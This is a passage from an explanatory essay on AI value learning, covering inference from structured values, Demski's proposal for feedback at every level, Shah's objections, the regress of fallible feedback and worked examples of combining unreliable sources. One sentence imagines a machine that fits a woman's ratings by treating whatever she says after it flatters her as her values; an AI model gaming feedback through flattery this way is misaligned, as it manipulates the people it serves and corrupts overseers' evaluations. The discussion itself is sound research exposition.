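A different kind of evidence comes from how a person's values fit together. De Font-Reaulx points out that a machine that learned only from choices would have no evidence of how people value new technologies or unprecedented disasters. He proposes inferring these values from more basic ones. Statistical methods can predict which songs someone will like from what similar people play, but they have no precedents for a new kind of catastrophe. An ordinary reward function doesn't help either, because it can record that someone values both being vaccinated and being free of flu, but not that they value one *because of* the other.

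He generalises the calculation for Miriam's vaccination, so that the value of any outcome *o* to a person is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x),

where r(o) is what the outcome is worth to her in itself, the sum runs over the further outcomes x that it affects, and Impact(o, x) is the difference that she expects o to make to her through x.

De Font-Reaulx uses this to extend a machine's knowledge to new outcomes, but it can also flag a possible mistake when a choice conflicts with what the rest of a person's values imply. Suppose the woman gets 2 units of pleasure from cake, but believes it raises her chance of an afternoon slump from 20% to 50%. If a slump is worth −10 to her, the added risk is worth −3 and the cake is worth −1 overall, so taking it would go against her own values.

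Whether taking the cake is a mistake depends heavily on the numbers. If a slump is worth only −5, the cake is worth 0.5 and she is right to take it. The analyst has to learn those numbers, and if he learns them from her choices, he needs a mistake model again. He could learn how she feels about slumps from choices that involve no cake, such as how much coffee she buys to prevent one or which meetings she moves to the morning. That would help, as long as temptation doesn't affect those choices in the same way. The method also assumes that people's values follow from one another as the formula requires. Someone will fail to value fruit if she has never connected her slumps with her lunches, which is a gap in her beliefs, or if she has made the connection and doesn't care, which is a difference in values.

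### Feedback on how to read feedback

Regret, revision and stated principles are all fallible, so an analyst has to decide how far to trust each one. In *Learning Normativity*, Abram Demski proposes that people should also be able to teach a machine how far to trust each source. He distinguishes what people do from what they would call correct, and asks how a machine could learn what is correct in this sense when nobody can supply a perfect example, rule or rating.

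A machine of this kind would treat every piece of feedback as evidence of limited strength. If the woman says the cake was a mistake, it might count this as 4 to 1 evidence that she values fruit more, which later evidence could outweigh. It could also reinterpret what she said. Demski imagines a machine discovering that his feedback is worse just before lunch, or that people who call something "weird" sometimes mean "unusual" and sometimes mean "bad". Lang and Forré (2025) pursue part of this idea in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They propose modelling evaluators' beliefs about what an AI system did in order to interpret their evaluations, because those beliefs may be false when the tasks are complex. If the woman wrongly thinks there was fruit left and complains that a machine brought her cake, her complaint shows that she wanted fruit, but not that the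 machine should have brought nothing.

Learning to interpret feedback requires a method, and the method may be wrong too. Demski therefore wants machines to let people give feedback at every level: on lunches, on how the machine infers values from lunches, on how it learns to make such inferences, and so on. He also wants people to be able to object to how a machine reached an answer even when they can't fault the answer. For example, if a machine predicted the woman's ratings very accurately by assuming that whatever she says after it has flattered her is what she values, she could tell it not to reason that way.

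Demski accepts in *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* that nobody can give separate feedback on infinitely many levels, and says that lessons from one level must therefore carry over to others. Otherwise the machine would stay too uncertain at the higher levels to learn much at the lower ones.

Rohin Shah doubts that people would give good feedback even a few levels up, because he thinks people who reason about how to think often miss considerations that would be obvious to them in a particular case. Most people can say whether Tuesday's cake was a lapse more reliably than they can say how much weight a machine should give to Tuesday's regrets. Shah also thinks the goal of learning at every level is more demanding than it needs to be, since a machine that had learned a decent notion of being helpful would probably do well enough.

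### Mistakes all the way up

The more basic objection behind Shah's practical doubt is that people can be mistaken when they revise a choice, express regret or endorse a rule. The analyst needs a reason to trust the woman's regret before using it to show that the cake was a mistake. If he asks her whether she meant it, he needs a reason to trust that answer too. Armstrong makes the same point about training a machine on statements that people have labelled as lies or half-truths, because the labellers also have biases and secrets.

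Demski's proposal doesn't escape this. In a review of it with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, Jérémy considers three ways to stop the regress and finds none satisfying. A machine could learn what people really mean by their feedback, but that restates the problem, because the lessons would be more feedback. It could apply one principle, such as a preference for simplicity, at all levels, but somebody would have to judge whether it was applying the principle well. Or it could have a single level that accepts feedback about itself. Where such a machine ended up would depend on where it started, and two of them might never agree. (The reviewers don't count this as a fault in a research agenda, which only has to identify good problems.)

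Despite the regress, we can still learn a lot from several unreliable sources if they agree and their errors are independent. Suppose the woman's regrets, the rule she endorses about lunch and what she orders a day in advance each identify the lunch she values more 70% of the time. If all three favour fruit and their errors are independent, the combined evidence that she values fruit more is (0.7/0.3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, compared with about 2.3 to 1 from each source alone.

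Independence means that, given what she values, an error in one source doesn't make an error in another more likely. If a health campaign at work has made her feel guilty about cake, it may affect her regrets, her principles and her advance orders together, and then the three count as little more than one source. Nielsen and Rehbeck's rules and revisions have a similar weakness. Each participant gave both within an hour, so one who misunderstood a rule when she adopted it may well have still misunderstood it when she revised her choices to fit.

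A small chance of a common cause limits the evidence much as a suspicion of temptation did. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the campaign makes every source favour fruit whatever she values, and that otherwise each source is wrong 30% of the time, independently of the others. Three sources that all favour fruit are then evidence of only 3.3 to 1 that she values it. Ten are weaker evidence, at 1.25 to 1, because ten such sources would rarely all agree without the campaign's influence, so their agreement is probably due to the campaign.

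If the errors really are independent, an analyst doesn't need to know in advance how accurate the sources are. Suppose he compares them on several hundred choices and finds that each pair agrees 58% of the time. If each source is right with probability a, whichever option she values more, two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.58.

This has two solutions, 0.7 and 0.3. Either each source is usually right or each is usually wrong, and their agreement can't show which, however often they agree. The analyst can rule out 0.3 for questions with known answers, such as which electricity tariff is cheaper or how often a coin lands tails. To rule it out for cake, he has to assume that sources that are usually right on those questions are also usually right about cake.
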